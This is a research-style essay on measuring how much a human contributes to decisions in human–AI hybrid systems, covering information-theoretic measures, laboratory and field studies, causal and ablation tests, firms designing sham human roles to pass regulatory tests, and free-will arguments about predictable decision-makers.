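The two measures are closely related. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that under log loss, a common scoring rule for probability forecasts, a signal's value equals the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the true outcome. Decision value is then also a difference between entropies, but of the outcome (will this borrower repay?) rather than the decision (will this officer approve?).

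They also show that a signal can be worth far more alongside another than alone. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and treatment is worth giving only if the chance of disease is above 50%. The AI and the doctor each detect 95% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to 16%, which is too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise it to 78%, so each signal is valuable for this decision only when the other is available.

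### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested whether decision value predicts which of two equally accurate AIs will help people more. They recruited 421 Americans online and showed each of them six features, such as year built and garage size, for 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants guessed each house's price, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their guess. More accurate guesses earned a larger bonus.

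Two of the six features were disguised. The year of remodelling became "Feature X" and the quality of materials became "Feature Y", both on altered scales, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand.

| | AI with all six features | AI with four features |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average error | 14.30% | 14.51% |
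| Decision value beyond people's guesses | 4.61 points | 2.00 points |
| Actual fall in people's error | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |

The AI with the higher decision value reduced error by 0.3 points more than the other, although their decision values differed by 2.6, and the margins of error on the two reductions overlap. People evidently didn't extract most of the extra information. They did better when the screen highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With that help, error fell by 6.94 points for the first AI and 5.31 for the second.

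Both actual improvements exceed the decision values, even though decision value is meant to be the most that an ideal user could gain, probably because the two have different baselines. Actual improvement is the gain over people's raw first guesses, whereas decision value is the gain over the best possible use of those guesses, with any consistent bias corrected. The AI probably helped people partly by correcting biases that the ideal user would already have removed.

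The experiment measured what AI adds to people, but the question about hybrids is what people add to AI. Guo and colleagues also built the information gap into the experiment deliberately. They then measured what people add to AI using chest X-rays, with blood tests supplying the right answer about heart problems. Radiologists' written reports added decision value to the predictions of all five image-recognition models the researchers tried, so the radiologists had noted something useful that the models missed.

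A third analysis used judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value available, unaided people's judgements about 15%, and the judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions about 30%. Leaving the final decision to people who had seen the AI's predictions therefore lost more than half of the value in those predictions.

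### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Researchers can calculate the responsibility measure either from a theory of what an ideal person would do or from what a real person did. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the two in the laboratory and asked people how much they thought they had contributed.

Sixty students played quality inspectors at a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. The experimenters controlled the students' ability by changing the overlap, so that an ideal inspector working alone would be right either 69% or 87% of the time. Every student worked with two classifiers, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. They judged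 100 items with each classifier, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two classifiers of equal ability. One gave errors the same weights as the students' scoring. The other was cautious and caught 99.6% of defects, but it also flagged 65% of good items. Felt responsibility in the table is the average answer to three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

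| Inspector alone | Classifier | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% right | 69% right | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% right | 87% right | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 69% right | 69% right | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% right | 87% right | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 69% right (second experiment) | 87% right | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 69% right (second experiment) | Cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with the theory's predictions and at 0.94 with felt responsibility. A high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. The theory predicted 12% responsibility for weak inspectors with a strong classifier, but the two experiments found 46% and 43%.

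These inspectors overrated their own judgement. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Part of their measured responsibility therefore came from overruling a light that was more accurate than they were, which lowered their accuracy. The measure counts this as a contribution, just as it counts the coin-flipper's answers.

People judged their own share fairly well here, unlike the users of the Lunar Lander copilot, who liked an assistant that may have done nearly all the work. But the task was simple, and they learned after every item whether they had been right. Their sense of responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed.

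### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator acts on the false report, the detergent ruins the milk.

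With nearly 3,900 alerts a month, an alert is true 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90% accuracy, whether a container was empty. Even when an operator remembers a container as full, the chance that it is empty is still 99.775%. Climbing up to look delays production, at a cost of 750 shekels if the alert was true, while flushing a full container costs 5,040. The expected costs for an operator who suspects a false alert are

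looking: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

An ideal operator therefore always presses the button. The alert then determines the action completely, so the operator's responsibility is 0. This is a theoretical score, based on what operators should do. An operator who sometimes climbed up to check would have a measured score above 0.

Five employees then rated how responsible an operator was for the loss in each of three imagined incidents. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five assigned little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, finance chief and production worker gave similarly high ratings. When the loss was only 400 litres and the alert more plausible, the supervisor, quality manager and finance chief assigned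 only partial responsibility. In the third incident, the operator caused a short delay by checking a true alert, and three of the five still held the operator responsible for the loss.

Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal because only one person in each job gave them. They suggest that managers may blame operators for rightly trusting a machine. But the supervisor reasonably replied that the operator could have called to ask. In the first incident, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation left out the option of calling. A call that costs less than about 11 shekels of working time could be worth making when an operator suspects a false alert, and the ideal operator's score would then no longer be exactly 0.

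### A single past decision

Entropy depends on how often different decisions occur, so it can't be calculated from one decision. But inquiries usually concern one event, such as the bank UBS's loss of more than $2 billion in 2011 through a trader's unauthorised deals. Its chief executive resigned after it emerged that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own systems.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for such cases. If the system acted alone, as when a car brakes automatically, they set the human share to 0. If a person chose the action, they compare three estimates of the probability that the warning was right: one from the system's information alone (*S*), one from the person's own information alone (*P*), and one from the best combination of both (*B*). The person's share of the information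 is

*D*(*B*, *S*) / [*D*(*B*, *S*) + *D*(*B*, *P*)]

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely incompatible ones. In their worked example, the system's warning alone implies a 72% chance of a real problem. The person's own observation implies 1%, and the two combined imply 8%. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the person's share is 79%, even though the system is usually the more accurate of the two.

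The second measure is how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected payoff of the chosen action, *U*, with that of the best one, *U*\*:

reasonableness = *e*^(*U* − *U*\*)

In the example, dismissing the warning had an expected payoff of 7.6, while acting on it had an expected payoff of −8.4, so dismissing it scores 1 even though the warning turned out to be right.

Both measures have limits. The first describes how an ideal person would have combined the evidence, because nobody can observe what the real person believed at the time. It also requires the system's usual error rates, which may be unknown for a rare failure. The second depends on the units of payoff. If two actions are worth $2,000 and $1,000, the worse one scores 0.37 when payoffs are measured in thousands of dollars, but practically 0 when they are measured in dollars. Anyone using it in a disciplinary case would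 have to set the scale beforehand.

### People and systems that change

The entropy measure assumes the system is stationary, meaning its probabilities stay the same throughout the record. Suppose an officer agrees with the AI's guess in every unsure case from January to June, then stops trusting it and disagrees with its guess in every unsure case from July to December. In each half of the year, the AI's outputs completely determine her answers, so she scores 0. If the tester pools the data from the whole year, she seems to agree at random and scores 0.20.

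Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it over time to see whether the result settles. In the laboratory, they used only data collected after people had stopped learning.

Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to decisions made while circumstances are changing. Their model replaces the entropy ratio with a measure of how strongly the automation causes the person's choice. It predicts that automation must be very accurate to have much influence, and that even then it is unlikely to sway a person who is good at the task. Influence is also sensitive to changes in the person's ability, such as those caused by fatigue, and this sensitivity creates what they call a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator could have a large share in decisions at the start of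 a shift and a much smaller one by the end, so a tester should calculate the score separately for different hours.

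## Cases in which the tests give a wrong answer

The tests described so far assume that changing the person's input will change the decisions if and only if the person contributes to them. This assumption fails when a person decides a case that would have had the same outcome without them, or when a system stops working without a person who adds nothing to its decisions.

### Backup causes

In the Predictable and Informed hybrids, removing the officer's input changes only half of the 200 decisions she settles, because the AI's guess agrees with her on the rest. If its guesses always agreed with her, removing her input would change no decisions, and she would appear to have no effect, like the person in the Idle hybrid.

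Like the but-for test in law, the removal test checks whether the decision would have been different without the person's answer. It gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same result. The simplest extra test is to reverse the officer's answers instead of removing them. Because the system still receives an answer, it doesn't fall back on the AI's guess, and all 200 decisions change, whereas none change in the Idle hybrid.

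In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a backup that would make even this test give a wrong answer. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt argued that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, and concluded that people can be morally responsible for things they could not have avoided.

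*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment's hesitation. Jones could have given a different sign, so he had an alternative, though a slight one. Such a sign helps a tester whether or not the reply successfully defends the principle, because a log can record it.

Suppose a lender's software issues the loan officer's answer when it matches the AI's, and otherwise replaces it with the AI's. Removing, shuffling or reversing her answers then has no effect on the decisions issued. A log of the replacements would show how often she tried to decide differently, and switching them off would show what effect her answers could have had. But with the replacements on, the software always issues the AI's answer, as the Idle hybrid does. The tests therefore correctly show that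 she has no influence, even if Frankfurt would hold her responsible for the approvals she chose to give.

### Degrees of responsibility in a small vote

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, which is about what caused a particular event. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Under the Halpern-Pearl account, her throw still counts as a cause because the result would depend on it in changed circumstances, such as Billy not throwing. Further conditions exclude Billy's throw, because his rock never hit the bottle.

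Chockler and Halpern turn this into a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this person. Someone who isn't a cause gets 0.

Imagine that a loan officer and two AI models vote on each application, and the majority decides.

| Officer | Model A | Model B | Result | *k* | Officer's degree |
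|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Approve | Not a cause | 0 |

In the second row, reversing the officer's vote changes nothing, but if one model had voted no, her vote would have decided the outcome. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter in a 6–5 win has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

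In their scheme, blame also depends on what the person knew. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is their average responsibility across the situations they thought possible. A loan officer who knows that the system ignores a random half of her answers is in a similar position.

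The account has to limit which changed circumstances count, or it will treat too many things as causes. Suppose candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that under the earlier versions even the two people who voted for B count as causes of A's victory. His revision lets us hold other facts as they actually were but not change them. Under this revision, no single vote in the unanimous loan vote is a cause, but any two votes together are, and each vote is part of a cause. A tester therefore has to reverse votes in pairs as well as one at a time to find this kind of influence.

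Actual causation is a poor basis for a rule about hybrids because it depends on how the software is written. With the program that replaces the officer's answer only when it differs from the AI's, she is a cause of every decision on which the two agree, according to Halpern's definition. This is because the decision depends on her answer if we hold fixed that no replacement took place. If the firm rewrote the program to issue the AI's answer directly, she would cause none of the decisions, though every applicant would get the same decision as before.

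### Earlier influence

A test may miss influence that a person had before the test began. Suppose a lender trained its AI on 5,000 of a loan officer's past answers, and the system has since recorded her answers without using them. Removing her input today changes nothing, although her way of judging applicants still affects every decision.

*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever with precise timing. Destroying the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement, had no visible effect on the skill, but rats that lost it before training could not learn the movements. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the area had been "tutoring" deeper parts of the brain. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) found that rats needed one pathway from the motor cortex to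 learn the skill but not to perform it afterwards. Silencing a pathway from the thalamus did disrupt the learned skill.

The result doesn't hold for every skill. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals needed the cortex to start and carry out a learned reach for a food pellet. That task required precise aim, whereas the lever task mainly required timing. The experiment also switched the cortex off suddenly, which can exaggerate a brain area's importance.

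A tester can detect a person's earlier influence on a hybrid by varying the choice that person made. If the officer trained the AI, the tester trains a second copy on a colleague's answers to the same applications, then compares the two copies on new cases. Two copies trained on identical answers may still differ, so this test needs its own noise floor. If such copies disagree on 3% of cases, while the copy trained on the colleague's answers disagrees with the original on 15%, then whose answers the AI learned from affects its decisions. If the person instead set a goal or wrote instructions, the tester can substitute those of another competent manager and rerun the cases, usually without any training.

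Earlier human influence doesn't by itself make a system a hybrid, since people also choose the goals and training data of a pure AI. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone takes part in today's decisions can accept the removal test's answer. That answer would mislead someone trying to find out who shaped the lender's policy.

### Borrowed judgement

A person's input can determine the decision even when the AI determines that input. Suppose an officer sees the AI's guess before answering each of her 200 unsure cases, and her answer matches it 180 times. If she approves half of the cases, shuffling her answers changes about 100 decisions, the same as for the officer who phones employers. The log doesn't show whether she agreed with the AI or copied it.

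The final log looks the same whether she reached her answers independently or followed the AI's guesses. To tell the difference, the tester can have her record an answer before she sees the AI's guess, then let her revise it. If her first answers already match the AI's in 175 cases, she reached nearly all of her judgements independently. If they match in only 110, she changed at least 70 answers to match the AI's after seeing its guess.

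A first answer is an imperfect record of independent judgement. People may defend an answer because they have already given it, which would make the AI look less influential than it normally is. An officer who has worked with the AI for a year may also have picked up its habits, so the tester should compare her with officers who have never used it. And an officer may change her answer because the AI pointed out something she missed, rather than out of deference.

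A record of the person's answer before they saw the system's advice also helps in applying Douer and Meyer's measure to a single past decision, because the measure requires an estimate of what the person's own information implied. If that information and the system's imply the same probability, the measure gives the person a share of one half. Without the record, investigators might mistake a copied opinion for an independent one that happened to agree.

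Advice can also shape what people ask for. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) studied 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They broke each goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. If the goal was an itinerary for a day in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model then traced each requirement to the messages that created or prompted it.

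The AI did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. It rarely set the overall aim but contributed far more of the details. In the chat logs, it created 33% of the requirements for writing tasks, 38% for planning and 47% for data analysis. It also influenced requirements that the user stated. In a small sample of these, the most common pattern was for the user to think of something to add or change after the AI produced a draft.

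The assistant's share of the requirements depended heavily on how the user gave instructions. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant normally created 31% of the requirements, but it created 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. In a separate comparison, requiring the assistant to send a message before each action raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%, probably because it then proposed plans instead of silently carrying them out.

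Ten people also planned trips with an AI and then saw an analysis of their conversations. After seeing it, they rated their own share of the work an average of 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Nine said the analysis showed them something they hadn't noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions." The researchers caution that seeing the scores in the analysis may have swayed people's ratings.

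These figures measure influence that a language model inferred from text. Kim and colleagues found its labels over 90% accurate in manual checks, but they didn't test what would have happened without the AI's suggestions. A traveller might have added the rest stop anyway, in which case the suggestion had a backup cause. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to plan the same trip with or without such suggestions and comparing their final requirements.

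A person can borrow a judgement and still take responsibility for it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of a scientist reviewing a paper with AI help. Ye sees no problem if the reviewer has examined an AI-written criticism and can defend it, but objects if the reviewer submits a criticism they can't evaluate. Tracing where the criticism came from doesn't distinguish these cases, so Ye proposes checkpoints at which a person must explain the reasoning, endorse the decision and answer for its consequences. A tester could likewise question the loan officer about a random sample of her decisions. Good answers would show that she understands the decisions, but the AI may still have made them.

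### Compensation and disturbance

Removing one part of a system can change how the other parts behave. The removed part can look unimportant if the others take over its work, or essential if they malfunction without its signal.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found the second problem in rats and songbirds. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats' performance collapsed after an injection of a drug that temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex, but rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still do the task when tested five to ten days later. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when a researcher accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy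 the area completely. Ten days later, without practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

Sudden and lasting removal of a part can give different results because the remaining parts may need time to adjust. When Otchy and colleagues silenced a region called Nif in adult zebra finches, the birds' songs became as unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. Other finches, whose Nif was permanently damaged, resumed singing two days later with nearly normal songs. In four birds with damage on one side of the brain, activity in a second region, HVC, dropped sharply once it lost Nif's signal. Both the song and the activity recovered over the next few days, so HVC could work without Nif once it had adjusted.

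The researchers call a part permissive if other parts need its activity but get no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that they can't get elsewhere. Sudden removal can make a permissive part look instructive. The extra test is to keep the part switched off and see whether the system recovers.

However, recovery could mean either that the missing part was merely permissive or that something else learned to do its work. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) added a third stage to distinguish these explanations in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*. They trained mice to detect faint images and used light to silence the primary visual cortex.

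| Stage | Silencing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief, on about a third of trials | Detection became much worse |
| 2 | Throughout each session, for six days | Detection largely recovered by the first full day |
| 3 | Brief again | Detection became much worse again |

By the third stage, the mice had gone back to relying on the visual cortex. If the rest of the brain had permanently adjusted to doing without it, they should have coped. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally guides this task, but that other areas can take over when it is unavailable for long enough.

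A tester can apply the same three stages to a hybrid whose AI continues to learn, by removing single answers from the person at random, then all of the person's answers for several weeks, and then single answers again. If performance falls in the first stage, recovers in the second and falls again in the third, the system normally uses the person's answers but has a substitute for them. If performance doesn't fall in the third stage, the result is ambiguous, because the AI may have learned the person's job permanently. The tester should therefore keep a copy of the AI from before the test.

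People can also compensate for the answers a tester removes. Suppose a lender calls in a second officer whenever the first misses five cases in a row. Removing scattered answers from the first officer would show her influence, but removing a whole day of them might show none, because the second officer would step in. The tester then has to remove both officers. If removing either one alone changes 10 decisions but removing both changes 120, each was covering for the other.

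### Self-repair in language models

Language models can compensate for a missing part without further training. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer often increased its effect. This made it hard to say which layer was responsible for the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They measured how much a head directly raised the model's score for the correct next word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this compensation in models of several families and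 sizes, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a step that rescales the model's internal signals.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden backups by removing components in combination. In its main example, GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the name changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

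Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. The heads whose removal has the largest increase in effect when the main heads are gone are likely backups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, while the best of the methods that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three different heads, which did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the three main heads and not general disruption.

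Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that such backups lie dormant until something fails. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two components carried about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing that signal, the researchers set it to different strengths, *λ*, where 1 is normal, 0 contains no information about the answer and −1 favours the opposite answer. The contribution of another component to the answer approximately followed a straight line:

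contribution = *own* + *γλ*

*Own* is what the component contributes when *λ* is 0, and *γ* is how strongly its contribution follows the main signal. The contribution of a backup that switched on after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights, because they already oppose the main signal in the intact model and oppose it less as that signal weakens. The same pattern appeared in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task. An apparent repair may therefore be the ordinary behaviour of components that were already active.

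A tester could alter the human input gradually, overwriting a tenth of the officer's answers, then half, then all of them. If the number of changed decisions rises steadily and then drops, a substitute has probably taken over. A test that overwrites all the answers at once would miss the drop.

### Manufactured dependence

A firm can also design a system to require a human signal, even though the system could easily be built to work without it. The Switch hybrid's confirm button supplies such a signal and is permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense.

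A known pass mark encourages firms to design systems around the test. Suppose a rule grants hybrid status to any system in which removing the person changes or stops at least 10% of decisions. The rule is meant to keep human judgement in the process, but the test measures only what happens when the person's input disappears. In systems designed without the test in mind, a high percentage may be a sign of human judgement. Once passing is worth money, firms will look for the cheapest way to raise the percentage, and requiring someone to press a button before decisions take effect costs much less than giving that person real influence.

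The easiest way to pass depends on the test. Shuffling the operator's inputs among cases exposes a design in which she only presses a confirm button, because the decisions stay the same. A firm might respond by having her copy a different code from the screen for each decision. This would pass the shuffling test, since mismatched codes would block nearly every decision, but the replacement test would expose it, since a program could read the codes from the same screen. Having her decide some cases by coin flip would pass the replacement test, because a program couldn't predict the flips. But repeating old cases would then reveal her inconsistency, and the results would probably get worse.

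Combining tests makes shams harder to miss because a sham must pass all of them. Someone whose input changes decisions, can't be reproduced by a program, stays consistent and improves results is not a sham. But combining tests helps only if they miss different shams. Two tests that each miss 30% of shams will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if both miss the same ones. Removal and the coin flip are a weak pair because the confirm button produces a false pass in both.

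Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hybrid whose human part does affect its decisions has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. A regulator could treat one failure as a reason to inspect the system, rather than as proof that the human part has no effect.

A confirm button that operators always press may still have a purpose, such as letting them stop a rare disaster. To check, the tester can add some clearly bad decisions to a copy of the system that can't issue them. If an operator refuses to confirm most of these, her veto works, but ordinary cases don't require it. If she confirms them all, the button only adds delay.

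### Reading the results together

The table shows how many of 1,000 decisions each test changes or withholds if, as before, the officers in the last two hybrids approve half of their 200 cases and the AI's guess agrees with them half the time.

| Test | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, with the system's own fallback | 0 | 1,000 withheld | 100 | 100 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 500 withheld | 100 | 100 |
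| Shuffle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replacement by a model of the person | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

- **No test has an effect.** The system probably ignores the person's current input. Check the logs for software that overrides them, reverse answers in combination with other inputs, and vary any earlier choices they made.
- **Only removal and the coin flip have an effect.** The system needs a signal but not the person's judgement. Impose a different fallback, and insert bad decisions to see whether the person would stop them.
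- **Shuffling has a large effect and replacement a small one.** The system uses the content of the answers, but a program could supply most of them. If the person sees the AI's advice, collect their answers beforehand to find out whose judgement it is.
- **Shuffling and replacement both have large effects.** The person contributes something that the model can't reproduce. Repeat old cases to rule out inconsistency, and check the results to see whether the contribution is any good.

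## How a rule should treat a human share that is real but predictable

Removing the person from the Predictable hybrid and using the AI's guesses instead changes 100 of its 1,000 decisions, or 10%. Replacing her with a model trained on her past answers changes 5, or 0.5%. Both figures are correct, so a regulator deciding whether this hybrid deserves a tax break reserved for hybrids has to decide whether a contribution counts if a program could have made it. At least four answers are defensible, and they suit different reasons for having the rule.

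### The case for not counting it

If the firm replaced the loan officer with the model, 995 of 1,000 applicants would get the same decision. The other five might get better ones, since models of experts often beat the experts they imitate, as Goldberg found with clinical psychologists. On this view, the firm pays her for work a program could do at almost no cost, and a rule that rewards the firm for employing her subsidises a formality. A firm that wanted hybrid status without the risks of human judgement would look for an officer whose answers it could predict.

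One reply is that having a substitute available doesn't change what the original did. In the example of the two children throwing rocks, Suzy's rock broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Someone who opposes counting a predictable human share can accept this, because the rule is meant to keep people in place from now on, not to assign credit for past decisions.

A better reply is that something would change. The 995 comes from cases like those in the sample. It doesn't cover an instruction to reject everyone from one neighbourhood. The officer might refuse that instruction or report it to a journalist, while the model would carry it out. Schulman's practical reason for keeping people involved was that AI-run firms might fail badly in strange situations. A government with that worry cares more about those situations than about ordinary loans. If one arises every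 five years on average, a year-long test has an 82% chance of containing none.

### The case for counting it in full

People with settled values are predictable. We can predict with certainty that a judge who never takes bribes will refuse the next one, but we still think the judge plays a part in the refusal.

Philosophers have worked this out in detail in the debate over free will. Determinism is the thesis that everything that happens follows inevitably from the distant past and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. David Hume gave one of its best-known defences in the eighteenth century. According to the encyclopedia's *Hume on Free Will*, he argued that people's actions follow regularly from their motives, temper and circumstances, and that business,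 politics and war all depend on our ability to infer one from the other. On the classical reading of Hume, an action without a cause would be random, and we couldn't attribute it to anybody.

Hume also noted that people who are deliberating feel they could go either way, while an observer who knows their character can usually tell what they will do. The loan officer may feel that each of her 200 cases is open, even though a model correctly predicts 195 of her decisions. Both can be true because her answer still depends on what she decides.

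The philosopher Susan Wolf adds that someone who can't help doing the right thing for the right reasons is no less free, since the ability to act irrationally wouldn't make anyone freer. But she thinks it would be unreasonable to blame people who were psychologically unable to act as reason required. A regulator applying this distinction would give credit for predictable good decisions but hesitate to assign blame for predictable bad ones, and so would have to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones.

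The practical argument against penalising predictability is that doing so rewards arbitrary decisions. Any model of an officer who decides her 200 cases by flipping a coin will get about 100 of them wrong, so she scores 10% on the replacement test, twenty times the Predictable officer's score. Applicants with the same finances should get the same answer, but a rule that withheld status from consistent officers would give lenders an incentive to treat applicants arbitrarily.

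Some people who accept that the brain obeys physical laws still think prediction threatens agency. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes a strong compatibilism, on which people would be free even if a machine could forecast everything they did. He leans toward a weaker form, on which physical law doesn't threaten freedom but such a machine would. He is interested in "Knightian" freedom, a kind of unpredictability to which nobody can assign reliable odds, unlike that of a coin toss.

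Aaronson's own discussion suggests why unpredictability is a poor basis for a rule about loan officers. He accepts that people are partly predictable, and a model that can forecast an officer's loan decisions can't predict whether the officer will resign next week. He also considers a hybrid of a fully predictable AI and a gerbil, in which the gerbil supplies the unpredictability. It would be strange if the gerbil made the AI free, and Aaronson treats unpredictability as at most a necessary condition of freedom. But if the gerbil's behaviour decided the cases the AI was unsure about, this hybrid would pass a replacement test that a careful but predictable loan officer fails.

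Most people seem to side with the compatibilists. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) described future brain scanners that could predict every decision perfectly. Most participants still attributed free will and responsibility to the people whose decisions the scanners predicted, unless the scenario let someone manipulate those decisions. The pattern was similar when mind-readers made the predictions. That exception matters for hybrids because a firm that owns a model of its officer and also controls what she sees on her screen could search for the arrangement of facts that makes her approve, and her answers would then be predictable because the firm had chosen them.

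None of this shows that society gains from having her decide on loans. A regulator can agree with Hume that her decisions are free and her own, and still think a program should make them. Counting her contribution in full therefore suits a rule meant to ensure that people make important decisions, even when a machine would make the same ones.

### Whether the person would depart from habit

A third answer is to count a predictable contribution if the person would abandon her usual pattern when given a good reason. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of responsibility. As a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains, they ask how the process that actually produced an action, which they call its mechanism, would respond if the reasons were different.

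Fischer and Ravizza had to decide how responsive to reasons the mechanism behind an action must be for the person to count as responsible. If it had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, because such a person is ignoring a good reason. If responding to a single reason were enough, someone with an insane pattern of responses would qualify. They settled on a middle standard, moderate reasons-responsiveness, which requires a coherent pattern of responses to reasons, including some moral ones.

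The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this standard with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She wouldn't stop for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would also stop for larger sums, she is responding to reasons. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, something is wrong with the process behind her choices. She can meet this standard and still ignore some good reasons. If she were told that her mother had been injured, she might keep dancing even though she admits she ought to leave. She would then be receptive to the reason, because she recognises it, but not reactive, because she doesn't act on it.

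A tester can check a loan officer using a copy of the system that can't issue decisions. In each of 40 old files, the tester changes one fact that should reverse the decision, for example by adding that the applicant's employer is closing. In another 40, the tester changes a detail that should make no difference, such as the applicant's first name. The officer gets both versions of each file, weeks apart and mixed with ordinary work.

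| Officer | Answers changed by a relevant fact | Answers changed by an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 34 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Repeats a habit | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Flips a coin | About 20 of 40 | About 20 of 40 |

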